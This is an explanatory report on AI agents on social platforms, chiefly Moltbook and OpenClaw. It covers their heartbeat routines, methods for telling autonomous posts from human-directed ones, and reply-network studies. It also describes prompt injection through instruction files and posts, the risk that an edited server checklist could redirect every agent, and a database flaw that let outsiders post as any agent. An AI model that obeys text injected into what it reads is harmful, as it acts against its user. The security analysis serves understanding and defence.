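# AI Agents on Social Platforms: Effects on Users, Public Discussion and Safety

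## What agent social platforms are and how an agent uses one

An agent social platform is a website or app where AI agents hold accounts and post, reply and vote, much as people do on Reddit or Facebook. The best-studied example is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026. Its rules allow only AI agents to post and limit people to reading.

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. On its own, a model does nothing between requests. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. The software sends the model text, runs any command in the reply, such as fetching a web page or sending an email, and returns the result to the model. It repeats this until the task ends. An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up and can instruct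 it. A personal agent acts for one person, its user, and has access to that person's accounts and data. The user is often also the operator.

Agents use Moltbook through an API (application programming interface) instead of clicking through web pages. An API is a set of web addresses to which a program can send structured requests. One address returns the latest posts, and another accepts a new comment.

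An instruction file is a text file, mostly in ordinary English, that an agent reads before acting. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and risk on Moltbook, names three that operators write: SOUL.md for the agent's persona, HEARTBEAT.md for its routine and MEMORY.md for what carries over between sessions. Websites also supply instruction files, typically a SKILL.md that explains how to use the site. The model receives these files and every post the agent reads as text, so there is a standing risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and the agent treats it as an instruction.

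Most of the research concerns Moltbook, a platform only for agents. People meet agents more directly in other settings. In some apps, the user is the only person, and agents supply every follower and reply. In shared forums, people and agents both take part. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that agents already contribute to Reddit and to the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. On other networks, personal agents act for people. For example, agents on the experimental dating site MoltMatch create profiles on their users' behalf. Findings from Moltbook do not automatically apply to these settings. In a shared forum, for instance, an agent's empty reply wastes a person's time rather than just some computing power.

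### From a simulated town to Moltbook

Researchers studied social behaviour among AI agents before agent social platforms existed. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents into a small simulated town. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agents organised social events, formed relationships and coordinated plans, though nobody had programmed those behaviours. But the town was a closed experiment, and its designers had given the agents goals, memory and a social setting, all of which make social behaviour more likely. The experiment didn't show whether agents would behave similarly on a live website.

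OpenClaw is free, open-source software that lets ordinary people run an agent continuously on their own machines. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It later became Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. The user chats with the agent through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal, and OpenClaw passes the text to an outside language model, such as one from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

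Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three main parts of OpenClaw. The gateway is the program that stays on, manages connections and runs tools. Skills are files that add particular abilities. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent without a human prompt.

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, though its earliest posts date from the day before. Schlicht said an AI assistant had written all of the site's code. The site is laid out like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, where other agents comment and vote. The votes count toward each author's karma score.

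Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. It did not disclose the price. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, the deal was due to close in mid-March, and Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In its statement, Meta praised the founders' way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory". This suggests that Meta wanted a way for personal agents to find one another at least as much as it wanted a forum.

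### How large Moltbook is

Moltbook's size depends heavily on what one counts. On 30 January the home page showed 32,912 agents and only 3,130 posts, according to a screenshot in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* by the programmer Willison (2026). Within three weeks of launch the site reported over 2.8 million registered agents, according to Chen and colleagues. By 6 June the home page listed 2,895,874, so nearly all of them had registered in those first three weeks. The page listed 206,839 of the agents as "human-verified".

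Zerhoudi and colleagues found that registering an agent takes one API call and no proof of identity. A person can then verify the agent by email and with a post on X, and about 7% of registered agents have been claimed this way. Verification shows that a person is responsible for the account, but not who writes the posts or how many accounts that person has. When Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each.

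The number of agents that have posted or commented is a better measure of size. In activity collected from 27 January to 6 October 2026, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*) found 184,909 such agents, which produced about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. They calculated that 12% of registered agents were active, using the early figure of 1.5 million registrations. With the June figure, the share is about 6%. The active total is smaller than the number of verified agents in June, so either many verified agents never posted or the collection missed some of them.

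Most of that activity came around the launch. The number of agents active in a given week peaked near 124,000, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time, although the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts daily. Using their own crawler, Zerhoudi and colleagues observed 120,852 agents over the first 40 days, fewer than De Marzo and colleagues count for the busiest single week, so the two crawls evidently differ in coverage. Even so, only a couple of hundred thousand agents have ever taken part and far fewer are still active, which makes the site much smaller than a society of three million.

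### One visit, step by step

In Moltbook's launch week, an agent joined after its user sent it a link to the site's skill file. The agent read the file, registered, and received an API key, a kind of password for programs. As the file instructed, it also added a Moltbook entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. In the version of OpenClaw current during Moltbook's first months, a visit went as follows.

1. The heartbeat fires. The gateway sends the model a stock message, reproduced in OpenClaw's documentation, with an instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md and "follow it strictly". If nothing needs attention, the model is to reply HEARTBEAT_OK.
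2. The model reads HEARTBEAT.md and comes to the Moltbook entry. If enough time has passed since the last check, the agent must fetch a second file, also named heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow that.
3. The agent downloads Moltbook's checklist. Until about 1 March 2026 this had eight steps. Moltbook then cut it to four, put replies to comments on the agent's own posts first, and added a warning not to post merely because some time had gone by.
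4. The agent requests its notifications and the feed through the API. The software places the returned posts in front of the model, together with the persona file and the other instructions.
5. The model generates a choice: write a reply, vote, start a post, or do nothing.
6. An API call carries out the choice, with the agent's key attached. Moltbook applies its limits at this point. Since 8 February, for example, an agent in its first 24 hours may make 3 posts and 20 comments. Since late February an agent must also solve a short mathematics puzzle before a new post becomes visible.
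7. The agent records the time of the check and the run ends. The gateway stays on, but the model generates nothing more until the next heartbeat or the next message from the user.

By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, the same conversation in which the user talks to it, so the model also receives that conversation's history when the agent visits Moltbook. OpenClaw estimates this history at around 100,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The user can choose a fresh session for each run, which cuts this to a few thousand. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. That seems too strong as a general statement, given this default and the existence of MEMORY.md, but it may well describe agents whose operators chose fresh sessions to save money. The default also means that the same model processes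 a user's private conversation and strangers' posts together.

### How often the heartbeat brings an agent back

Two intervals affect how often an agent checks Moltbook. OpenClaw's timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of connecting to Anthropic's models. The Moltbook entry in HEARTBEAT.md then sets a minimum gap between checks of Moltbook. Having two intervals causes some of the confusion about how often agents check. Some sources say every 30 minutes and others say every four hours or more, and both are right for different dates.

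When Willison copied out the entry on 30 January, that gap was "4+ hours", so an agent on the 30-minute default would have woken about eight times for each check of Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's files and concluded that the gap changed to 30 minutes on 5 February. The four-hour figure therefore holds for roughly the first week, and the 30-minute figure after that. Schlicht was already giving a figure of about 30 minutes in launch week, which fits OpenClaw's timer better than Moltbook's instruction at the time. Agents probably didn't all switch at once, since an agent that had copied the old entry would presumably follow it until the agent or its operator edited the file.

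Operators don't have to follow either interval. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its agents every 20 minutes and got about 400 sessions from each in a week, where a strict schedule would have given 504. The busiest accounts do not seem to follow a heartbeat. Among the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data collection, Zerhoudi and colleagues found typical gaps of under four minutes between actions. One account logged 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A language model cannot read a post and write a reply in that time, so the account must send its output in batches or run on a plain script. De Marzo and colleagues describe every agent in their data as an OpenClaw agent, which is doubtful because anything that can make an API call can register.

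OpenClaw has since replaced the old heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job, according to its *Heartbeat migration*, an undated page from after July 2026. The job now contains the instructions, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md as it runs. A new installation still wakes its main agent every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets a different interval.

### Where a person can step in

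Most of a person's influence on an agent comes before it visits the platform. The operator picks the language model, writes the persona and the routine, and decides whether to install the Moltbook skill. *When Agents Talk* therefore concludes that the human creator determines what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, and compares the agent to a "programmable persona". The study also notes that some operators give their agents a lot of latitude, which weakens the conclusion, since a two-line persona file leaves nearly everything to the model.

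Between visits, the user can change the heartbeat's interval, restrict it to certain hours or turn it off. The user can also wake the agent on demand or tell it in chat to post something. An autonomous post is one that an agent makes on its own schedule, without a person prompting that post. On the site, it looks the same as a post the user asked for.

A person has the least control over an agent during its visit. The standard routine has no step for anyone to approve a post before it goes up. By default, the earlier version of OpenClaw did not send the heartbeat's report to the user, who might learn of a post only by looking at Moltbook. New installations of the later version send reports to the owner by private message.

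Whoever controls Moltbook's server has a different kind of power, because agents repeatedly fetch its checklist and follow it. Willison warned during launch week that if the site's owner turned dishonest or an intruder got in, editing that one file could redirect every agent that fetched it. Moltbook used the same power legitimately when it rewrote the checklist around 1 March. Meta gained that power when it bought Moltbook.

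A person can also post without using a model. An API call carries a key and some text, and anyone who has the key can send one by hand. Keys were easy to get in early February, when Gal Nagli of Wiz found exposed credentials that would have let an outsider pose as any agent on the site, Fortune (2026) reported. Nagli also said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a given post.

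## Telling agents' own posts from posts that people directed

An autonomous post on Moltbook looks the same as one that a person requested or wrote. Much of the early excitement about the site depended on the posts being autonomous, because people shared posts about machine consciousness and a lobster religion as agents' own ideas.

### Why authorship was doubtful

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service whose public key normally appears in the code of a site's web pages. The key is harmless if the site's owner has set rules on what each visitor may read and change, but Moltbook had not set them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone who copied the key could read the API keys of all registered agents, post as any of them, and rewrite existing posts. Wiz tested this by editing a live post. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found the same hole independently, and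 404 Media reported it on 31 January. Moltbook finished closing it by 01:00 UTC on 1 February. Wiz doesn't report how many outsiders had used the hole, so the account name on a post from before then is weak evidence of who wrote it.

People could still post by hand afterwards, using a key from their own account. Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, did so by copying the commands from the agents' instructions, and wrote about it on 3 February. *Moltbook's Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports MIT Technology Review's finding that a person had written one of the most widely shared posts, about bots wanting private spaces away from human observers. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, described a less clear case to Fortune, in which an AI writes the post but a person's prompt has guided the topic.

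Wiz also concluded from the 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The owner count can't support that by itself, since a person with 88 agents may let all of them run on their own schedules. The average also includes every account that someone registered with a script and never used. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found 18,651 owners in a dataset of 55,932 agents that had posted, or about three agents each if every agent had an owner on record.

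Another clue is the time of day when agents are active. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Because software can run at any hour, they took this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively. But the pattern could also arise because many OpenClaw agents run on someone's own computer, and the heartbeat stops when that computer goes to sleep. Some users also restrict the heartbeat to certain hours. The daily cycle therefore shows that people's routines affect when agents run, but it doesn't show that people prompt the posts.

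The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 early posts and called attribution on the site "fundamentally ambiguous". Some later studies have narrowed their claims accordingly. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that accounts were non-human, and limits its findings to text that its scoring rubric flagged as agent-like. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) treats the ambiguity as part of the site's design and as a reason to be cautious about any claim of emergent behaviour.

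### Li's timing method

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to distinguish the two kinds of posts by their timing. Under Moltbook's launch-week instructions, agents checked the site about every four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt agents whenever they like, so uneven gaps between posts would suggest that a person was involved.

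The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean allows an account that posts hourly to be compared with one that posts daily.

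An account with gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours between posts has a mean gap of 4 hours. The gaps differ from the mean by 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0, so the average of the squared differences is 0.02. The square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.14, and dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.04. An account with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11.7 and 4.0 hours also has a mean gap of 4 hours, but the differences are −3.9, −3.8, 7.7 and 0, which give a standard deviation of about 4.72 and a coefficient of about 1.18. Li would call the first account autonomous and the second human-influenced.

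Li applied this calculation to 226,938 posts from 27 January to 10 February, leaving out comments because agents often comment in reaction to something. Li also dropped gaps of less than one second between posts as probable duplicates. The analysis covered only accounts with at least five posts, which left 9,838 of 55,932.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
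| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

When the bands are added together, 15.3% of the authors Li could classify count as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The 5,387 authors classed as human-influenced make up less than a tenth of everyone who posted.

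### Where six viral themes began

Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had drawn press attention. For each one, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post or comment, and checked the timing of the account behind it.

- Talk of consciousness first appeared on 28 January, from an irregular account.
- Cryptocurrency promotion and Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, both appeared on 29 January, from very irregular accounts.
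- Hostility to humans appeared on 30 January, from an account in the mixed band, with a coefficient of 0.881.
- The accounts that first wrote of a secret language and of "my human" had posted too little to classify. Moltbook's own skill file suggested the "my human" phrasing.

Li concluded that no theme came from a clearly autonomous agent, and that people probably staged the consciousness claims, religion and manifestos through agents. This conclusion is much too strong, because only four of the six originators could be classified, and only 15.3% of classifiable authors count as autonomous. Four of those authors picked at random would all be non-autonomous about half the time.

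The keyword search is also an unreliable way to find where a topic began. It counted any post containing "existence" as being about consciousness and any post containing "humans are" as anti-human. Even if it found the true first mention, later agents may not have picked up the topic from that post, particularly when the topic is as widely discussed as machine consciousness.

Li describes the first post in the consciousness case as a discussion of error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and finds it consistent with careful human composition. But language models routinely produce that sort of text. The author was apparently an agent called Dominus, whose activity Lewis (2026) examined separately in *Autoreflection*. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software was sending the comments, but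 the timing doesn't show whether a person had told Dominus to talk about consciousness.

### What irregular timing can and can't show

Purely random posting gives a coefficient of variation near 1, because the standard deviation of the gaps between posts equals their mean. Li's threshold for human influence is therefore close to the value that random posting would produce.

An agent on a strict schedule may not score low either, because agents check the site more often than they post. If an agent checks exactly every four hours and posts with the same probability, *p*, at each check, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its checks scores about 0.71, in the unclear band. To score below 0.5, an agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

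Agents can also score above 1 without anyone prompting them. Lewis lists several causes: another account mentions the agent and triggers a run, the site's rate limits force it to retry, the laptop shuts down, or the user runs out of paid tokens. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes agents that the researchers ran themselves and knew were automated, yet sometimes restarted by hand and at a different frequency after a technical failure. Moltbook also caused some irregularity when it shortened the gap between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. An agent that posted at every check, every four hours for a week and then every 30 minutes for the next five days, would score about 1.2.

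The inference can fail badly for the busiest accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same statistic for the 100 most active accounts, this time counting comments as well as posts, and classed 99 as irregular using a cut-off of 0.7. Yet more than a quarter of the gaps between these accounts' actions were shorter than a second, so they are plainly automated. The gaps didn't fit a purely random process either, because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses.

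The method can also wrongly rate an account autonomous by chance. Five posts give only four gaps, and four random gaps will score below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which of the two standard formulas for the standard deviation one uses. Li's whole autonomous group is about that share of accounts, although the chance of this error falls quickly as an account posts more. An earlier version of Li's analysis accepted accounts with only three posts and rated 26.5% of them autonomous, as one would expect if luck played a part.

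Regular timing also doesn't mean that an agent chose what to say. A person can write the text, or a detailed script for it, and schedule the agent to post it every four hours. In the earlier version, Li rated a group of 156 posts about minting a token called CLAW as 64% autonomous and described it as technical discussion. But Zhang and colleagues found the same CLAW-minting text posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which is hard to explain as agents freely deciding to talk about CLAW.

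If uneven timing revealed human involvement, one might expect it to occur alongside other signs of it. Li looked for signs in the content, such as promotion or language suggesting that a post completed an assigned task, and in the ownership, such as an owner whose X account had no followers. Both had only a tiny association with timing, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The earlier version, which used a smaller dataset, had reported somewhat stronger associations.

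Li interprets timing, content and ownership as capturing separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, but it means that neither content nor ownership supports the timing labels, and Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the labels on. Almost all the evidence for the method therefore comes from what happened after the database breach.

### The 44-hour shutdown

After the breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were directing the accounts with irregular timing.

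The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% in the main results because it comes from the earlier version of the study. That version covered ten days instead of fourteen, accepted accounts with three posts, and classified 7,807 authors. The final version has new classifications but keeps the old comparison. The 87.7% for early returners would still be high against a baseline of 54.8%, but it would also need recalculating under the new rules.

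The dates of the outage are also inconsistent. Li places it between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is 68 hours, whereas a 44-hour outage would have ended on 2 February. Even the shorter outage conflicts with other records. Wiz found it could still edit live posts at 00:31 UTC on 1 February, Lewis quotes posts that one agent made later that day, and *MoltNet* (2026) lists several datasets with activity for 1 February. Moltbook may well have gone offline for a while, but posting doesn't appear to have stopped for 44 hours, so it is unclear whether Li's six-hour window covers the time when agents came back.

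An outage also makes regular agents look irregular. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it, it has eighteen 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, which gives it a score of 1.46. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. Any agent that posted both before and after it would therefore tend to be classified as human-influenced.

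Even if the difference is real, the order in which agents returned is evidence only of their owners' attention. Every owner had to reconnect an agent after the reset, whether or not that owner had ever prompted a post, so the agents of attentive owners would return first. Those owners may also be more likely to direct posts, but the restart doesn't establish that. Li's percentages, with 15.3% of classifiable accounts regular and 54.8% irregular, are best read as a description of timing, not as an estimate of how many accounts had people choosing their posts.

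### Coordinated accounts

Timing is much better evidence when several accounts post at nearly the same times. Coordinated accounts look independent, but one operator runs them. Li found four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, that together wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the 405,707 Li had collected up to 5 February. Two or more of the four commented on the same post 877 times, with a median of 12 seconds between their comments. Almost all their comments with a readable date came on 5 February. By far the most likely explanation is that one person ran all four with a script.

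The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected. Moltbook's post records indicate 3.86 million comments by 10 February, so the four accounts' share of all comments on the site could be as low as 3%. In Zhang and colleagues' data, however, three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site came from accounts in this group. After 5 February the group nearly stopped, and its share of collected comments fell to 0.5%. Li then saw smaller operations that a detector looking only for 12-second gaps would have missed, some sending batches within a second and others a comment every three seconds.

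Zhang and colleagues searched more broadly and found signs of coordination in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of those they studied. They looked for names built on a common pattern, duplicate text, and pairs of agents active at the same times. They found 301 groups of similar names, the largest with 141 numbered variants, and 160 pairs whose periods of activity overlapped by more than half. The closest pair had an overlap of 95.3%.

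The total depends a good deal on how one defines coordination. Li used names alone to put 31% of an early set of 22,020 agents into groups, but one of the largest groups consisted of 125 accounts with names based on "Gpt", which strangers could easily have chosen. Zhang and colleagues, on the other hand, will have missed some duplicates because they relied on a public archive, described in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), whose collector could fetch at most about 36,000 posts a day and began collecting comments only on 2 February. So 13.7% is a reasonable rough figure for accounts with visible signs of coordination, but the share of accounts under common control could be higher or lower.

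Coordinated accounts can still post autonomously. For example, one owner might run fifty agents and have a model write every post on a schedule. Those accounts would share an operator and perhaps one set of instructions, so a researcher would be wrong to treat them as fifty independent agents arriving at the same idea.

### The reverse CAPTCHA

In February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out people instead of programs. It poses a lobster-themed math problem in garbled text and gives little time to answer. A language model can usually read the text and reply in time, but a person working by hand would struggle.

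A person can easily get around this test by writing the post themselves and running a script that has a language model solve the puzzle and submits its answer. Passing the test therefore shows only that a model was available when the post went up, not that the model wrote it. The test also can't filter out posts that people ask their agents to make, since the agent can solve the puzzle itself. The viral posts of launch week went up before the test was introduced, so it didn't screen them.

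Real agents can also fail AI-verification challenges. Lewis describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, including pairs of comments over 500 characters long that arrived within milliseconds of each other. Moltbook later suspended it for failing one of these challenges, then reinstated it.

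## Whether agents hold real exchanges: the illusion of sociality

Moltbook's public record rarely shows who decided on a post, but it shows which account replied to which. Researchers can therefore study whether the accounts hold conversations, even when it is unclear who is behind them.

In the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied, from 28 January to 5 February 2026, agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They seemed at first to have built a society, as they wrote about governance and trade, offered each other support, and set up 50 communities about religion. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had a lobster god named Lorb, five tenets, and a doctrine that likened consciousness to molting. Despite its press coverage, its community had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

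The paper says that governance, economies and organised religion emerged within three to five days. Most of the evidence for this is a keyword search, which found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy, 81,219 of cooperation and 74,138 of conflict. A mention means only that a message contained a word from that topic's list, so the counts don't show that any agent made a rule that others followed or that two agents traded anything.

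Keyword lists can also match many irrelevant posts. In the same study, 55.5% of posts matched a list of cryptocurrency terms, largely because the list included "molt", which is part of the site's name. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found identity language in 68.1% of distinct messages, using a list that included "think", "feel" and "being". Copied text inflates the counts further. About half the comments in Zhang and colleagues' data were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 10,637 times, so a single keyword in it would have added 10,637 mentions. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data.

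### Measuring reciprocity, depth and breadth

Researchers look at who replies to whom to see whether messages form a conversation. Suppose account A writes a post, and B, C, D and E each comment on it. A replies to B's comment, B replies to that, and nobody writes again.

Reciprocity is the share of connected pairs of accounts in which each has replied to the other. In this example, A forms a connected pair with each of the four commenters, but only A and B have replied to each other, so reciprocity is 25%. Many network researchers instead count links, where a link runs from one account to another that it has replied to. Each of the four commenters has a link to A, and A has one to B, which makes five links. Two of the five, those between A and B, are returned, so reciprocity by this method is 40%. If *p* is the share of pairs that are reciprocal, the share of links that are returned is 2*p*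 ÷ (1 + *p*), which is nearly double *p* when *p* is small.

Reply depth is how far a comment sits below the post. Four of the six comments here are top-level, meaning they reply directly to the post. Zhang and colleagues give a top-level comment a depth of 0, which puts B's second comment at depth 2. Holtz starts at 1, which puts the same comment at depth 3.

Interaction breadth is the number of different accounts an agent interacts with. If replies in either direction count, A has a breadth of four and each of the others has a breadth of one.

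### What Zhang and colleagues found and claimed

Zhang and colleagues report that 4.1% of 148,273 interaction pairs were reciprocal. Their appendix lists 3,083 mutual pairs and 142,899 one-way pairs, so the 4.1% is evidently a share of links, which counts each mutual pair twice. About 2.1% of connected pairs were reciprocal.

Threads were also shallow. 88.8% of comments were top-level and only 0.09% were at depth 2 or beyond, with a maximum depth of 4. Spam explains some of this. The four coordinated accounts that Li identified wrote 96,867 of the comments in this dataset, or 28%. But even if all of those were top-level, about 84% of the remaining comments would be too.

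Almost half of the communities (47.3%) died within an hour of being created. This is weaker evidence, because creating a community took very little effort and an automated account called AmeliaBot had reserved 30.1% of them. Only a tenth of its reservations received a post. Zhang and colleagues also give no comparable figure for Reddit, where people start many communities that fail.

Zhang and colleagues sorted agents with at least three posts into four groups by how densely their posts used identity language, such as "consciousness" and "autonomy". The groups averaged 18.0, 31.1, 35.4 and 22.1 partners, from the least identity talk to the most. The top group had 38% fewer partners than the group just below it, which they call the "performative identity paradox". In the abstract, they write that agents who discuss consciousness most "interact least", but in their data the group with the least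 identity talk had the fewest partners.

Post length might explain this pattern without any paradox. When an agent writes only a few short posts, one or two keywords can make its keyword density very high, and having none makes it zero. Agents with short posts would therefore tend to fall in the top and bottom groups. Short posts also get less engagement on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found an engagement rate of 16.6% for posts of up to ten words and 84.8% for posts of 500 words or more. Zhang and colleagues don't report checking for the effect of length.

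The phrase "illusion of sociality" refers to the gap between "social *output* and social *substance*". The claim is that agents have mastered the content of social life but don't produce its working structure of reciprocal relationships, deep threads and lasting participation. It concerns patterns of replies, so it doesn't depend on whether agents have feelings or understand what they write. Someone who judges a system of agents by its number of communities or messages may therefore overestimate how well the agents are coordinating.

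### Two other studies of the same network

Holtz covered only the first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The threads look much like those in Zhang and colleagues' data. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and the maximum depth was the same, though Holtz reports it as 5 and Zhang and colleagues as 4 because they start counting from different numbers. But reciprocity was far higher, at 19.7% of links, or about 11% of connected pairs. Holtz still considered this low, citing rates of 30% to 70% on some human networks. The median agent received replies from six others and replied to one.

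Zerhoudi and colleagues covered 40 days and found a reciprocity of 3.3%, again as a share of links. In 85.6% of threads with any comments, no comment received a reply. In 91.4%, the author of the post never commented. Reddit authors also stay out of most of their own threads, but Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that they take part in roughly 30% to 40%.

They also tested whether comments engaged with the posts above them. A classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of comment-to-post relations, and conflict in only 0.01% of all relations. The near-absence of disagreement is meaningful, but the 64.6% is harder to interpret, because a comment that welcomes a newcomer makes no argument and is still social. Vocabulary overlap between top-level comments and posts was 3.2%, measured as the number of different words they shared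 divided by the number of different words across both texts. This measure gives short replies low scores. A comment of 20 different words on a post with 150 can score at most about 13%, even if every word in it comes from the post.

Zerhoudi and colleagues went back to 7,243 busy posts, collected their full threads, and found one with a depth of 47. The maximum depth of four in Zhang and colleagues' data therefore reflects what their archive had captured, and agents occasionally went much deeper. Long chains are still rare. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 93.4% of 11.25 million comments were at the top level. It also found that 0.16% of posts held 52.8% of the comments, most of them short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots, so any average over all comments describes those bots more than the typical agent.

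### Why the reciprocity figures differ

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found the lowest reciprocity, about 1% over the first twelve days. All four studies give reciprocity as a share of links, and the last column converts it to a share of connected pairs.

| Study | Period | Comments collected | Share of links | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 115,031 | 19.7% | 10.9% |
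| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 345,580 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | 192,410 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 6.7 million | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Price and colleagues collected only top-level comments, at most 100 per post, and counted two agents as reciprocal only if each had commented on a post by the other. In the five-account example, their data would omit A's reply to B, and reciprocity would fall from 25% to zero. Only 26.7% of the accounts they observed had both posted and commented, so nearly three-quarters could not have had a mutual tie. Price and colleagues describe their daily reciprocity values as lower bounds.

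Missing comments also lower measured reciprocity. Suppose an archive captures one comment in ten at random, and agents A and B have each replied to the other once. If the archive has A's reply, there is a one-in-ten chance that it also has B's. A true reciprocity of 20% of links would then appear as about 2%. Zhang and colleagues' archive may have been about that incomplete. It has 345,580 comments, but Chen and colleagues found an average of 31.7 comments per post across 184,262 posts written by 6 February, which implies about 5.8 million. The true reciprocity could therefore be well above the measured 4.1%. Multiplying by ten wouldn't give a reliable estimate, though, because real gaps aren't random and an archive is more likely to capture replies in both directions when two agents reply to each other repeatedly.

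The same problem affects Zerhoudi and colleagues' estimate less. They had 6.7 million comments when Moltbook was reporting about 12 million, so correcting for the gap might roughly double their 3.3%, which would still be far below what Holtz found in the first days. The remaining difference probably reflects a real change, as the site grew from a few thousand agents to more than a hundred thousand, many of which never came back. In Price and colleagues' data, 46.3% of accounts acted exactly once, and an agent that leaves after one comment can't answer a reply.

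Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tried to separate low reciprocity from this sort of uneven activity by comparing the network on 2 February with shuffled versions of it. The shuffling changed which accounts each agent replied to and which replied to it, but not how many. Among groups of three accounts, patterns with mutual replies were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones. So the mix of one-time visitors and very busy accounts doesn't fully explain the lack of mutual exchange. Timing might explain more of it, because shuffling can connect two agents that were never active on the same day.

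### Human-like patterns in the crowd

De Marzo and colleagues give a more favourable picture of the agents. In the October 2026 revision of their study, they removed spam-flooded posts and found that Moltbook as a whole follows many of the same statistical regularities as human sites. A few posts and communities attract most of the activity. Interest in a post fades about as fast as it does on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

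On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook, a discussion ten times as large has only about six times the upvotes. Some of Moltbook's early patterns disappeared as the site aged, including the simple power law that the number of comments per post followed at launch.

These regularities are weak evidence that agents hold real exchanges. Holtz points out that heavily unequal activity and short paths between accounts arise in many networks that aren't social. Scripts that each comment on whatever is at the top of the feed could produce unequal attention and fading interest without reading each other's replies.

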